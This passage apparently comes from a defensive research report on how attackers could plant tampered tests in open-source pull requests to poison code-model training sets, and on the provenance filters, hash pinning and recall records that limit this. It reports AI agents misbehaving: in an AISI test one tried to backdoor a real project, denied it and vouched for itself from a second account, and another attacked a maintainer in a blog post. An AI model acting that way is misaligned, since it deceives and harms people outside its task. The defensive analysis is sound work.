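Other factors would raise the number of tampered tasks an attacker needs. A model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails, and many repository tasks are hard. When Badertdinov and colleagues gave 300 of theirs to seven models, the best, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 32.7% in at least one of three tries. If a model in training could solve only a third of the tampered tasks, an attacker would need about 600 to get 200 that had any effect. Current models solve more, so fewer tampered tasks are probably wasted this way, but a stronger model may also make the attacker's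 chosen mistake less often. Developers also discard tasks for reasons such as difficulty or duplication. Many of the tests an attacker could get past a careful maintainer would only omit a check, which has a much weaker effect than rejecting secure code.

### One contributor, a group and the size of the set

For a set like SWE-rebench V2, 200 tasks is probably too many for one patient contributor to supply by working across ordinary projects. Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining control of xz-utils, and an average project yields nine tasks from all its contributors combined. Someone who writes much of a busy project could supply that many, even working slowly, because Badertdinov and colleagues' tasks date from 2014 to 2025 and whoever builds the set can collect a decade of one person's work at once. This is a reason to limit how many tasks any one contributor can supply.

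An organised group could plausibly reach the number needed. Ten people who each submitted one suitable pull request a week would need about seven years if their pull requests survived the pipeline at the average rate, but only about a year and a half if they chose projects that the pipeline could install. However, their tests would have to keep rewarding the same flaw, and a builder who compared tests across projects might notice it. The group would also have to put in a lot of effort for a result that it could not easily measure.

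A malicious contributor could more easily supply enough tampered tasks for a small training set, mainly because it draws on fewer projects. SWE-Gym has 2,438 tasks from 11 repositories, an average of about 220 each. Someone who wrote a quarter of the qualifying changes in a repository with that many tasks would have supplied about 55. That is close to the number that worked in Guo and colleagues' imitation training, and some developers do train models to imitate attempts that passed the tests. Developers also tend to repeat small sets more times during training. No one has tested whether the number of scored attempts matters more than the number of tasks, but if it does, 40 tasks repeated 25 times, with eight attempts each time, would match the 8,000 attempts in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

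Two hundred tampered tasks would make up only 0.025% of SWE-Universe's 807,693 tasks, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably include none. But SWE-Universe takes about 15 tasks from an average repository, so about 13 repositories could supply all 200, fewer than would be needed in SWE-rebench V2, which is a smaller set. If the number of tampered tasks matters more than their share, adding ordinary tasks will not reduce their effect, but adding tasks whose tests penalise the flaw might. A builder relying on a set's size for protection should therefore find out how many of its tests check, for example, that expired tokens are rejected.

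## Judging contributors when signs of trust can be faked

To supply dozens of tampered tasks, an attacker would have to get many tests merged, and a builder can look up the account behind each pull request. GitHub shows the account's age, which projects have accepted its owner's changes and what other users have written in reply. Most of this record used to take a person's time to produce, but an attacker can now get some of it cheaply by buying it or having AI agents do the work.

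### What the signs cost

Only stars have a published price. The other entries in this table are rough judgements based on the cases described below.

| Sign | Cost to earn honestly | Cost to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | Time | The same time, or the price of an old account |
| Merged pull requests | Hours or days of work each | A short run of an AI agent |
| Stars | Usually years of useful software | $0.10 to $2.00 each |
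| Endorsements by other users | Work that strangers notice and value | A second account |
| Verified identity | Some privacy, and for some people safety | A convincing impersonation |
| Standing across several projects | Years of work that unconnected maintainers have reviewed | Nearly the same work, or a stolen account |

The star prices come from *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024). The researchers searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred one project and then became inactive, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects at about the same time. They found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. They set aside projects where such stars were only a small share of the total, which left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts that had probably taken part in organised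 campaigns. At the prices they found, the 25 stars that SWE-rebench V2 requires of a Python project would cost between $2.50 and $50.

The detector cannot prove that a particular star was bought, but its results look sound overall. By January 2025 about 90% of the suspected repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. Most of the suspected repositories probably offered malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools, and 84% were active for less than ten days. Only 229 had links to published packages. Few would have ended up in a training set, so the study is stronger evidence that stars are cheap to buy than that existing datasets contain projects with bought stars.

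An attacker can get an old account by waiting, as an honest contributor does, or by buying one, and can let several accounts age at once. Jia Tan opened a GitHub account in January 2021, so it was about 17 months old when Lasse Collin merged the first tests. A one-year minimum would have admitted those tests. A builder who does use account age should measure it on the date of the pull request, because the account keeps aging afterward. If nobody had discovered the attack, Jia Tan's account would now be nearly six years old.

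Merged pull requests used to be better evidence, because each one had to satisfy a maintainer. On 1 February 2026 someone opened a GitHub account in the name of Kai Gritun. Within two weeks the account had opened 103 pull requests across 95 repositories and had 23 commits merged into 22 projects. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that the projects included Nx, a widely used development tool, and that the profile did not disclose that an AI agent was doing the work. The agent then emailed maintainers asking for paid work and cited its merged changes as proof of competence. Nobody has shown that any of the changes were malicious, and some maintainers evidently found them useful. But the account built a record in days that a curator might mistake for months of a person's work.

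Others have run similar agents for money. *I Sent 240 PRs to Open Source Repos Using an AI Agent* (zk0x, 2026) describes an agent that ran on a $20-a-month server and got 72 of 240 pull requests merged in a week. By the owner's count, it earned more than $500, so building a record of merged work can pay for itself. About 82% of the merges came from three repositories, so the account would have impressed a builder less if they had counted the projects that repeatedly accepted its work instead of the merges.

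The number of pull requests merged on GitHub also tripled in less than a year, to 220 million a month, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

GitHub's own labels can also mislead. In June 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation warned maintainers about accounts that commented on or approved long-closed issues and pull requests, which made their owners look like contributors to well-known projects. Solar Designer (2024), in *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs*, relays a related case from the Linux kernel, which does not accept changes through GitHub. GitHub marked an outsider's pull request as merged because Linus Torvalds had accepted the same change from somebody else by email. A pipeline that relied on the label would credit the wrong person. A builder can avoid this by checking the project's Git history to see who wrote the commits and who accepted them.

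An endorsement is worth something if it comes from a person with no connection to the author. The accounts that pressed Collin to hand over xz were probably not independent in this way. A study by He and colleagues found that about 78% of the accounts in fake-star campaigns did almost nothing but star projects. They seldom wrote comments or opened issues, which are harder to fake. The study's data end in 2024, and an AI agent can now write a plausible comment. Even in those data, about 15% of the accounts had a realistic mix of activity, and the researchers could not always tell whether a real person was behind them.

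Verified identity makes a contributor easier to hold responsible, which may deter some people, but it is weaker evidence of what they intend. The maintainer of jqwik who hid an instruction to AI agents in his software already had his users' trust and did not need a false name. Identity checks can also fail. The attackers in the Axios case, described below, impersonated a real company founder well enough to get through a video meeting.

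A good reputation across several projects is probably the hardest sign of trust to fake, provided that the builder looks for depth. Kai Gritun's 22 projects show that breadth alone is now easy to achieve. It is much harder to keep the trust of several experienced maintainers who do not know one another, over years, with changes that they then have to maintain. An attacker could still do it by contributing honestly until the attack. A builder should also check whether each project's maintainers judged the contributor themselves or relied on another project's judgement, as OSS-Fuzz relied on xz.

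### The AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 an AI agent produced several of these signs at once while attempting an attack nobody had asked for. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was testing how well seven models could break into simulated company networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the agent, which was running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent had wrongly concluded that this would help it solve the exercise.

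According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the attempt lasted 34 hours, and neither the project nor its maintainer had any connection to the test. The agent's pull request included a working bug fix as cover. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. It then posed as a user of the software on a second account and said it had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. The maintainer closed the pull request anyway.

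AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks, to measure the models' full ability. Neither model is available to the public in that form. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two across its 35. Most of the 19 were steps in one agent's sustained effort, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often such attacks occur or to compare the two models fairly.

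AISI also found that faulty instructions had led agents in some runs to believe that they could not solve the task by permitted means. This explains only part of the behaviour, which also appeared in runs with correct instructions. The agents had no instructions for or against deceiving anyone. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. AISI cannot say how likely such behaviour is in other settings, and it has found no resulting harm. Still, in a passage quoted in Socket's *UK Cyber Test*, AISI calls this the first time it has seen unprompted deception of such severity against a real person.

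For a dataset builder, the incident mainly shows how little time it can take to fake signs of trust. The xz attacker took months to arrange a useful fix, a friendly reviewer and patient replies, while the agent supplied versions of all three in less than two days. But the agent's accounts were new, so even a modest age requirement would have excluded its work. Someone could get around that requirement by using agents to keep several accounts active for a few years, although nobody is known to have done so.

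People noticed and stopped the attack, but the pull request contained malware that they could find. A member of the public suspected this and opened the code in an isolated environment to check. Running a tampered test would give a bystander no such evidence.

Maintainers may also give way under pressure. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) recounts how, in February 2026, Scott Shambaugh closed an AI agent's pull request at Matplotlib, a popular charting library, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh did not merge the change, but a less patient maintainer might have, and the pipeline would have recorded the merge as ordinary approval.

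### Stolen accounts

All of these signs belong to an account, so anyone who takes over the account gets them too. This happened in March 2026 to Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios, a library that JavaScript programs use to send requests over the web. People download it more than 100 million times a week from npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages.

In an account quoted in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), Saayman says that about two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a well-known company invited him to what looked like the company's internal chat system, with staff profiles. He then joined a video meeting with what seemed to be a group of people. During the meeting he installed what he took to be a missing component, which gave the attackers control of his computer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers belonged to a North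 Korean group known as UNC1069.

On 31 March the attackers used Saayman's npm account to publish two malicious versions of Axios. They also controlled his GitHub account and used it to delete the first public reports of the problem. Another maintainer noticed but could not shut out Saayman's account, because it had more permissions than his own (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026, *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*). He contacted npm, which removed the versions about three hours after the first appeared. Saayman had protected his account with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. VentureBeat (2026) counts this as the third major npm compromise in seven months, all through maintainers' credentials.

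The attackers added a malicious dependency to the published Axios package but left the source code unchanged, so a pipeline that built tasks from the repository would have copied nothing harmful. But with the lead maintainer's GitHub account, they could probably have merged a tampered test under the maintainer's name, which any reputation rule would rate highly. The preparation took about two weeks, compared with more than two years for the xz attack.

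One weakness of planting tests through a stolen account is that the owner usually tries to get it back. The Axios attack set off alarms within an hour because it put malware on people's machines. A thief who only merged a test would have attracted less notice, but Saayman or a colleague might still have questioned a change that Saayman did not remember making. Tafani-Dereeper also found signs of the takeover in npm's records, which showed that the account's email address had changed and that the malicious version had bypassed the project's usual automated release process. A builder could look for similar departures from a maintainer's habits, such as a merge without the usual review, though maintainers also skip steps when they are in a hurry.

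Sometimes nobody can establish who controlled an account. In May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, found an AI agent operating through a contributor's account. He wrote on Fedora's mailing lists that the agent had taken over dozens of bug reports and submitted an incorrect fix to Anaconda, the Fedora installer. It answered the maintainer's objections at such length that he eventually merged the change. A reply in the contributor's name said that someone had stolen his credentials. Williamson noticed that the reply did not read like the man's earlier emails and that the GitHub account it now gave as his official one was an hour old. He said he could not tell whether the story was true, the contributor had run the agent himself, or a thief was still writing the emails.

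Williamson found nothing outright malicious. According to the summary of *LWN*'s article *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, several other projects had accepted pull requests from the agent, and Fedora withdrew the account's group privileges. Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* adds that the Anaconda developers reverted the patches. One developer wrote that the account had at first looked like an eager newcomer, and that an automated attempt to repeat the xz attack might look much the same. The earliest suspicious activity was on 7 April, seven weeks before Williamson raised the alarm. A dataset collected during those weeks could have included changes that the project later removed.

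### Attempts to measure reputation

Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues (2025), in *ARMS*, propose a system that would give maintainers a score for a contributor's security record. It uses seven signals. Two of them concern vulnerabilities, either in the contributor's own changes or in the outside packages they rely on. The other five cover protections in the projects they run, such as code scanning, signed releases and rules against unreviewed changes. In its simplest form, the score for contributor a is a weighted sum:

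R(a) = α₁S₁(a) + α₂S₂(a) + … + α₇S₇(a)

Each S is a signal's score between 0 and 1, and each α is a weight that the researchers would set from data. Work on widely used packages counts for more. The system then adjusts the total for how long the contributor has been active and how well connected they are to other contributors, and compares it with the scores of others.

Kalu and colleagues argue that Jia Tan would have scored low on arriving at xz in October 2021, because the account was less than a year old and had hardly any public work. This is plausible for the start of the attack, but by February 2024 the same account had two years of visible work and a maintainer's position, and the adjustments for time and connections would have raised its score. The researchers accept that no reputation system works against someone who deliberately builds trust over a long period, but note that such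 attacks take substantial resources. They exclude stolen accounts because the score assumes that the same person always controls the account.

The proposal also measures skill more than honesty. It treats contributors as well-meaning people who may make mistakes, which suits a maintainer worried about careless code, but someone planting a tampered test might be a very good programmer with an excellent security record. Several of the inputs can also be manipulated. A project's owner can switch on many of the protections in its settings, and one proposed measure of a package's use is its number of stars. Nobody has yet shown that ARMS scores predict anything. ARMS is still a design, with an evaluation plan that includes comparing projects that suffered known attacks with similar ones that did not.

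Kalu and colleagues suggest that a contributor's reputation matters less for a program's ordinary functions, because contributors supply tests that show whether the code works, and more for security, which tests seldom establish. A dataset builder can't use this argument unchanged, because in a training task the contributor's tests are themselves in doubt. The builder needs other evidence that the code works and that it is secure.

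Researchers have also tried to judge individual changes by whether they fit a contributor's usual behaviour. Kalu and colleagues cite *Anomalicious* (2021), a tool by Gonzalez and colleagues for finding unusual and possibly malicious commits, and suggest that odd timing or unusual connections between accounts might help reveal intent. This approach seems better suited to detecting stolen accounts than patient malicious contributors. A thief may work at different hours or on different files from the account's owner, but another test from someone who has always written tests for the project would not look unusual.

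Kalu and colleagues draw on studies of how maintainers decide whom to trust, including a 2022 interview study by Wermke and colleagues and a 2025 study by Hamer and colleagues of reputation among Rust programmers. They conclude that projects may consider a newcomer's standing and connections but rarely apply security criteria, mostly for lack of resources, and that reviewers tend to favour people they already know. A patient contributor becomes familiar to reviewers over time, so their later pull requests may have had less scrutiny than the first few. A builder who samples tests for closer reading should therefore include some from the later pull requests of long-standing contributors.

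### Newcomers and anonymous contributors

Rules based on reputation shut out people who have done nothing wrong. Everyone's first pull request comes from an account without a record, and some programmers have good reasons to hide their names, such as an employer who forbids outside work or a government that watches them. Kalu and colleagues expect that some people would contribute less if they knew a system was scoring them. They suggest limiting such scoring to the most important projects, asking contributors for consent, and treating missing information as unknown rather than as a bad sign. They recommend extra review rather than rejection for people with short histories.

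These objections are serious when a maintainer is deciding whether to accept a change, but a dataset builder's decision affects a newcomer much less. Leaving a newcomer's pull request out of a training set does not undo the fix, take away the credit or stop the project from merging their next one, and the newcomer will probably never know it was left out.

Because of that difference, a builder can tolerate many more mistakes than a maintainer can. Suppose a set of 32,000 tasks contains 200 tampered ones, and a rule catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 160 tampered tasks and about 1,590 untampered ones, so roughly nine in ten flags would be wrong. A maintainer who turned contributors away on that basis would soon have few left, but a builder who dropped the flagged tasks would lose only about 5% of the set. The 80% catch rate is optimistic when attackers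 have spent years earning a good record, and even at that rate 40 tampered tasks would remain.

The reply only partly answers the objection. A builder who published a list of distrusted contributors could harm innocent people, and other projects might copy the list. In their work on fake stars, He and colleagues faced the same problem. Even a detector that was right 99% of the time would have wrongly accused about 180 repositories, so they mostly avoided naming any. Strict rules would also remove more tasks from small projects and rarer programming languages, where few contributors have long public records, so the model might learn less about those languages.

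Rules that only demand time also exclude every honest beginner, while a patient attacker just waits until he qualifies. Such rules help against hurried attempts like the one AISI saw, but a builder should not expect much more from them.

A builder has to recognise the same contributor from one task to the next in order to limit how many tasks one person supplies, or to find all their tests if something goes wrong. A pseudonym that someone has used consistently for years serves this purpose as well as a legal name, which makes anonymous contributors easier to accommodate. This method fails when one person uses several pseudonyms, and public records alone will often not reveal that.

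## Setting provenance filters and keeping records for recall

A model builder who cannot tell a patient attacker from an honest volunteer can still limit what either contributes to a training set. Provenance filters do this using mostly public facts, such as who approved a change and when. Some tampered tests will pass any filter, so the builder also needs records that make it possible to find and withdraw one person's work years later.

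### Rules for admitting tasks

The broadest rule is to admit only repositories that a curator has chosen by name. The curator would first check who reviews each repository's changes and whether those people comment on tests as well as code. This is practical for a few hundred projects, but not for the 52,960 in SWE-Universe. A minimum star count is quicker to apply, but people can buy stars. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) also cites earlier work suggesting that filtering by stars or forks does little to improve the quality of training data.

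A curator who chooses a repository may still not know who wrote the files in it. Jahanshahi and Mockus traced the files in The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models, through the history of nearly all public projects. Depending on the version of the collection, 11% to 15% of the files also appeared in other projects. In roughly two-thirds of those cases, the collection listed the wrong project as the source. A carefully run project can therefore contain a test that someone copied from a project the curator would have rejected.

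GitHub records who approved and merged each pull request, so a program can also discard changes that nobody but the author accepted. Lins and colleagues note that a project can set GitHub to refuse changes that lack a certain number of approvals, and a curator might favour projects that do. The rule fails if the approver is the author's second account or approves without reading. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026), which considers having several parties sign each software release, likewise cautions that every signer has to review the code.

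Tasks are safer still when one person wrote the fix and another wrote the tests, because the pipeline's before-and-after check then compares the work of two people. If a test rejects secure code, an honest programmer's secure fix will fail it, and the pipeline will discard the task. A test that omits a security check would still get through. One person usually writes both the fix and the tests in a pull request, so few tasks would qualify, and separate authorship works better as a preference than as a requirement. A builder could, for example, train on such tasks more often.

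To apply this rule, the builder needs to know who wrote each test, but the pull request identifies the authors of only some of them. Most of a task's tests are usually pass-to-pass tests from earlier changes, so a test that an attacker planted in 2022 could help score a fix that an honest volunteer wrote in 2025. A filter that checked only the volunteer would miss it. Git's `blame` command lists who last changed each line of a file, and a program can use it to attach a name to each test. That person may only have corrected the indentation, so a curator should follow the history further back when it matters.

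Holding back recent commits gives other people time to find a problem. Under a 90-day rule, a change merged on 1 June becomes available for training on 30 August. The builder must then check the project again and drop any change the maintainers have since reverted, or the delay achieves nothing. At Fedora, seven weeks passed between the first suspicious activity and the alarm, after which developers reverted the agent's patches. A 90-day hold with a final check would probably have kept those patches out. SWE-rebench V2's tasks span more than a decade, so if they were evenly spread, the hold would delay only about 2% of them. The builder should count from the merge date on GitHub or the date of the first download, since anyone can set the date inside a Git commit.

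Capping the number of tasks from each contributor limits the damage when other rules fail. If no contributor may supply more than 20 tasks, an attacker who needs 200 has to run at least ten accounts. The cap should apply across projects, because a patient contributor may work on several. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Jia Tan in multiple GitHub projects. Every variant that a pipeline generates from one pull request should also count toward the contributor's cap.

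A second cap, on each repository, limits what a dishonest maintainer can do by approving work from other accounts. *SIEVE* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes a tool for assembling code collections that works similarly. It counts how many functions and classes each repository could supply, then gives each an allocation so that a few large projects do not dominate. The tool skips test files, so a builder would have to adapt it to include them.

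Projects whose control has recently changed hands deserve extra review. Signs include a new person making releases, a new owner of the GitHub organisation or a new contact address. Most such changes are innocent, because volunteers retire and others take over, so it is sensible to keep the project but read the new maintainer's tests and approvals before admitting them.

### The rules applied to xz

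The files that Jia Tan planted in xz would have done nothing on a training machine, but they show which rules would have kept out a known attacker's work. The tests that Lasse Collin merged in June 2022 are a harder case. As far as anyone knows, nobody tampered with them, but if Jia Tan had, they would have resembled the attack that dataset builders need to guard against.

| Rule | Files planted on 23 February 2024 | Tests merged on 10 June 2022, had they been tampered with |
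|---|---|---|
| Chosen repositories only | Admitted if the curator chose by importance | Admitted on the same basis |
| Approval by someone else | Probably excluded, since Jia Tan could add them alone | Admitted, because Collin merged them |
| Different authors for tests and fix | Given low priority | Given high priority when they scored someone else's fix |
| 90-day hold | Excluded until the disclosure | Admitted from September 2022 |
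| Caps | Limited in number | Limited in number |
| Extra review after a change of control | Reviewed, if the curator noticed the right event | Not reviewed, because Collin was still in control |
| Minimum number of stars | Admitted | Admitted |
| Valid signature | Admitted | Admitted |

The hold looks like the most successful rule for the planted files. Jia Tan added the files 35 days before Andres Freund published his findings, and a 90-day hold would have lasted until 23 May. It would also have covered the first backdoor commit, which Przymus and Durieux date to 22 January. Some Linux distributions benefited from a similar delay. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) reports that adopting new releases in stages reduced the number of affected systems in Debian.

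But Freund investigated because the backdoor used processor time, which a tampered test would not do noticeably. Tampered tests from June 2022 would have cleared the hold on 8 September 2022, more than 18 months before anyone had a public reason to suspect their author. A hold is still worth having because it takes little effort and works against malware, stolen accounts and clumsy attempts. Lengthening it to a year would add little protection against a tampered test that nobody is looking for.

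The criteria a curator uses to choose repositories also affect whether a compromised project is included. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives xz the maximum score on two measures of how far important Debian packages depend on it, so a curator looking for important, widely used software would have picked it. The paper interprets xz's community review score of 0.58 as a sign of inconsistent checking, but this interpretation was made with knowledge of the attack. Przymus and Durieux describe xz as a quiet project with one developer and about ten active people in its chat channel. Requiring several active reviewers would have excluded xz, but also a great many honest projects.

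Control of xz passed to Jia Tan in stages, which makes it hard to decide when extra review should start and end. Przymus and Durieux record that Jia Tan created the project's GitHub organisation on 12 December 2022 and became the default contact the same day. A year of extra review starting then would have ended two months before the planted files arrived. The review would have covered those files if the year had started in March 2023, when version 5.4.2 was released, or in January 2024, when the project's website moved to a page under Jia Tan's control. So each new event of this kind should restart the review period.

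Extra review might still have failed, because the planted test files were binary and reviewers could not read them. Lins and colleagues recommend that projects store the commands that generate such files instead of the files themselves. A curator could refuse tasks that depend on binary data of unknown origin.

### What signatures and attestations establish

A programmer signs a commit with a private key, and anyone can check the signature against the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this version of the code. Sigstore, a signing system for software, replaces long-lived keys with temporary ones. The signer proves an identity by logging in to an existing account, and Sigstore enters the signature in a public log (Enyedi, 2026, *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*). The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts)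 standard includes a format for build records, which identify the build system, its instructions and settings, and the exact versions of the components it used.

All of this evidence shows which account or machine produced something and whether anyone has changed it since, but not what the author intended. The manually uploaded xz archives came with signature files that correctly showed which key had signed them and that they had not been altered since. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* points out that Jia Tan was a trusted publisher whose own key would have signed the malicious release.

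Hamer and colleagues compared the techniques used in the xz attack with the tasks that ten security frameworks recommend, and identified 29 tasks that would counter at least one technique. SLSA includes 7% of these tasks, and OpenSSF Scorecard, which rates the security practices of open-source projects, includes 14%. All ten frameworks together include 90%. These percentages measure coverage, not a framework's chance of stopping an attack, but they are a good reason not to accept a contributor's tests just because a project has a high Scorecard rating or an SLSA record.

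Attestation is more useful against stolen accounts. Lins and colleagues observe that only the real maintainer can recognise a commit that a thief made in the maintainer's name. A public log lets the maintainer check for such entries, but it helps only if someone does so.

A dataset builder can also attest to their own work. An SLSA record for each container image would show which system built it and from which commit, making a replaced image easy to detect. Lins and colleagues describe another framework, in-toto, that makes named people responsible for each step from source code to finished product and lets others verify that no step is missing. A builder could use it for pipeline steps such as extracting the tests, rewriting the task description and preparing the container. That would show whether a tampered test came from the original project or from someone inside the pipeline.

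### Pinning tasks by hash

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. If anyone changes the file, the fingerprint changes too. Pinning a dataset means publishing the hash of each item so that later users can confirm they have the same data.

Publishing hashes became more common for AI datasets after Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described the risk of omitting them in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Many image collections were only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloaded the images separately. Some of the domains had expired and were for sale, so anyone who bought them could replace the images after the curator had checked them. The researchers called this split-view poisoning. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of the 400 million images in LAION-400M. They proposed publishing a SHA-256 hash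 for each image, and six of the ten datasets they studied now do so.

Hashes protect only users who check them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download programs for each and found only one per dataset that verified them. Hash checks also reject files that were changed for harmless reasons. Of 3.3 million images in another collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because websites had resized or otherwise altered the rest.

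Code is easier to pin than web images. A Git commit's identifier is a hash that depends on the project's files and earlier history, so `base_commit` pins the code in an SWE-bench-style task. The builder has to pin the test patch, problem statement and container image separately. Storing the image is better than rebuilding it from instructions, since a rebuilt image may include newer packages and get a different hash.

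Carlini and colleagues' defence assumes that the curator is honest and the original list is clean. If a test has already been tampered with, pinning it guarantees that everyone receives the tampered version. Pinning therefore cannot replace the rules on contributors, but it makes copies of a tampered test much easier to find later.

Carlini and colleagues also proposed the forerunner of the 90-day hold. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots, and an attacker who predicts when a page will be copied can vandalise it just beforehand. The researchers suggested holding each snapshot back while trusted editors corrected it. They estimated that extending the delay from five minutes to a day would let editors revert 90% of vandalism on the English Wikipedia in time, up from 50%. They warned that this would not help against changes that look valid to a human reader, which is also the main weakness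 of a hold on tests.

### The cost of false alarms

Nobody has measured how well any of these rules detects tampered tests, because there are no known examples to measure with. The arithmetic of rare events still gives a builder some idea of what to expect. Suppose that T of a set's N tasks are tampered, and that a filter catches a share c of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. The number of flagged tasks is then:

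cT + f(N − T)

If 20 of the 32,079 tasks that Badertdinov and colleagues released were tampered with, a filter that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would miss four tampered tasks and flag 16, along with about 1,603 ordinary ones.

| Tampered tasks in the set | Tasks flagged | Tampered tasks flagged | Tampered tasks missed | Ordinary tasks flagged for each tampered one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
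| 0 | 1,604 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 20 | 1,619 | 16 | 4 | 100 |
| 200 | 1,754 | 160 | 40 | 10 |

The total number of flags hardly changes from row to row, so the builder can learn almost nothing from it about whether an attack has taken place. A builder with no tampered tasks would still have 1,604 flags to deal with.

Dropping every flagged task would remove 1,619 tasks, or 5% of the set. The containers for OpenSWE's 45,320 tasks cost about $891,000, or about $20 each, so replacing the dropped tasks at that price would cost about $32,000. If an engineer earning $100 an hour spent half an hour reviewing each flagged task, the review would take about 810 hours and cost $81,000. For common kinds of task, replacing flagged tasks is probably cheaper than reviewing them.

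Dropping every flagged task is probably also safer than reviewing them. A reviewer can keep an ordinary task only by deciding that its tests have not been tampered with, and some of those decisions will be wrong. If reviewers recognised half of the 16 tampered tasks that the filter flagged, the other eight would return to the set, which would then contain 12 tampered tasks instead of only the four that the filter missed.

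Reviewers also reject tasks for reasons unrelated to tampering. According to *RealSWE* (2026), 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and unsuitable tests to produce SWE-bench Verified, and kept 500. A review of 1,620 flagged tasks would be similar in size, and might leave far fewer than 1,603 of them.

Review makes more sense when tasks are hard to replace. Let r be the cost of reviewing a task, v the cost of replacing it, q the share of flagged tasks that are tampered, m the chance that a reviewer passes a tampered one, and h the harm the builder expects from each tampered task that gets through. Review is then the cheaper choice when:

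r + qmh < v

With q at 1%, m at one half and r at $50, a task that costs $20 to replace is never worth reviewing. One that costs $500 is worth reviewing if the builder puts the harm below $90,000. These figures are invented, and h is very hard to estimate, but the formula shows why applying a single policy to the whole set would be wasteful.

The difference matters most for rare languages, because an average loss of 5% can hide much larger losses in individual languages. Suppose a language has 300 tasks, half of them from projects whose only maintainer merges their own changes. A strict rule on approval would remove 150 tasks, and there might be no others to replace them. Reviewing all 150 at half an hour each would take 75 hours, which many builders could manage. Exempting the language would take even less work, but it would make these projects the easiest way to get tampered tests into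 the set. Badertdinov and colleagues already accept less active projects in rarer languages, and they plan to add more such languages.

Before dropping tasks, a builder should also check how many of them have tests that penalise insecure code. In the earlier simplified example, 40 tampered tasks rewarded code that accepted expired login tokens, and only 30 others penalised it. A filter with the rates above would leave eight tampered tasks and about 28 that penalised the flaw, so more tasks would penalise it than reward it. But if many of those 30 tasks came from security libraries with a single maintainer, a rule on approval might remove most of them and undo part of the benefit.

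### Records to keep for each task

When a project exposes a malicious contributor, a builder needs to know which tasks that person influenced and which models were trained on those tasks. The usual task format, which *SWE-World* also follows, does not include the author or the approver, so the builder would have to look them up on the project's page, which may not be possible after an attack. According to Przymus and Durieux, GitHub suspended the accounts of Jia Tan and Collin on 28 March 2024 and restored Collin's only on 2 April.

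| Record | Use in a recall |
|---|---|
| Repository, pull request and commit | Finding the original change |
| Author of the fix and of each test | Finding everything the person wrote |
| Approver and merge date | Finding what the person accepted from others |
| Hashes of the test files and container image | Recognising copies |
| Dataset version, source dataset and variants | Finding other places where the task exists |
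| Training runs, with the result of each test | Finding affected models and judging the effect |

The builder should store each person's permanent GitHub account number as well as their username, which they can change. It also helps to save the configuration used to collect the data. Rahman and colleagues' tool writes a manifest for each collection with all its settings and details of every repository, and it labels each record with the exact commit. A builder can use such a manifest to work out why a task got into the set and whether other tasks got in the same way.

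*OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) presents a system that carries authors' names through the later stages of data processing, where pipelines often lose them. Each training record links to its sources, which link to their authors, so marking one author as withdrawn produces a list of every affected record. In a collection of about 220,000 Wikipedia pages, marking an author took about 22 milliseconds. Xue also tested the system on Linux kernel source code, using `git blame` to identify the authors.

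Without such links, a builder might have to discard the entire dataset. In a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia records, Xue found that doing so would delete 101 times as many records as necessary if the contributor to be removed had worked on 1% of them, and 1.3 times as many if it was a program that had edited nearly 80%. A patient attacker would be much more like the 1% contributor. Xue acknowledges that users cannot add the links to an existing dataset. A builder should therefore save contributors' names when collecting the tasks, even if there is no immediate use for them.

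These records create a privacy risk because they could help someone target individual contributors. Xue suggests replacing names and email addresses in the working files with coded identifiers and storing the key to them elsewhere, encrypted. Only the few people who would handle a recall need the key.

The builder needs a separate record of which tasks were used to train each model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train What You Deploy*, fixed a manifest before each comparison of two training methods, including the starting model, the random seed and the order of the tasks. Such a manifest shows which tasks a run was supposed to use, but training systems discard failed or incomplete attempts, so the builder also needs a log of what the run actually used.

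### Rehearsing a recall

A builder can practise a recall by picking an honest contributor at random and pretending that a project has just exposed that person as malicious. For example, the builder might pick someone who worked on a networking library, while one model is in use and another is in training.

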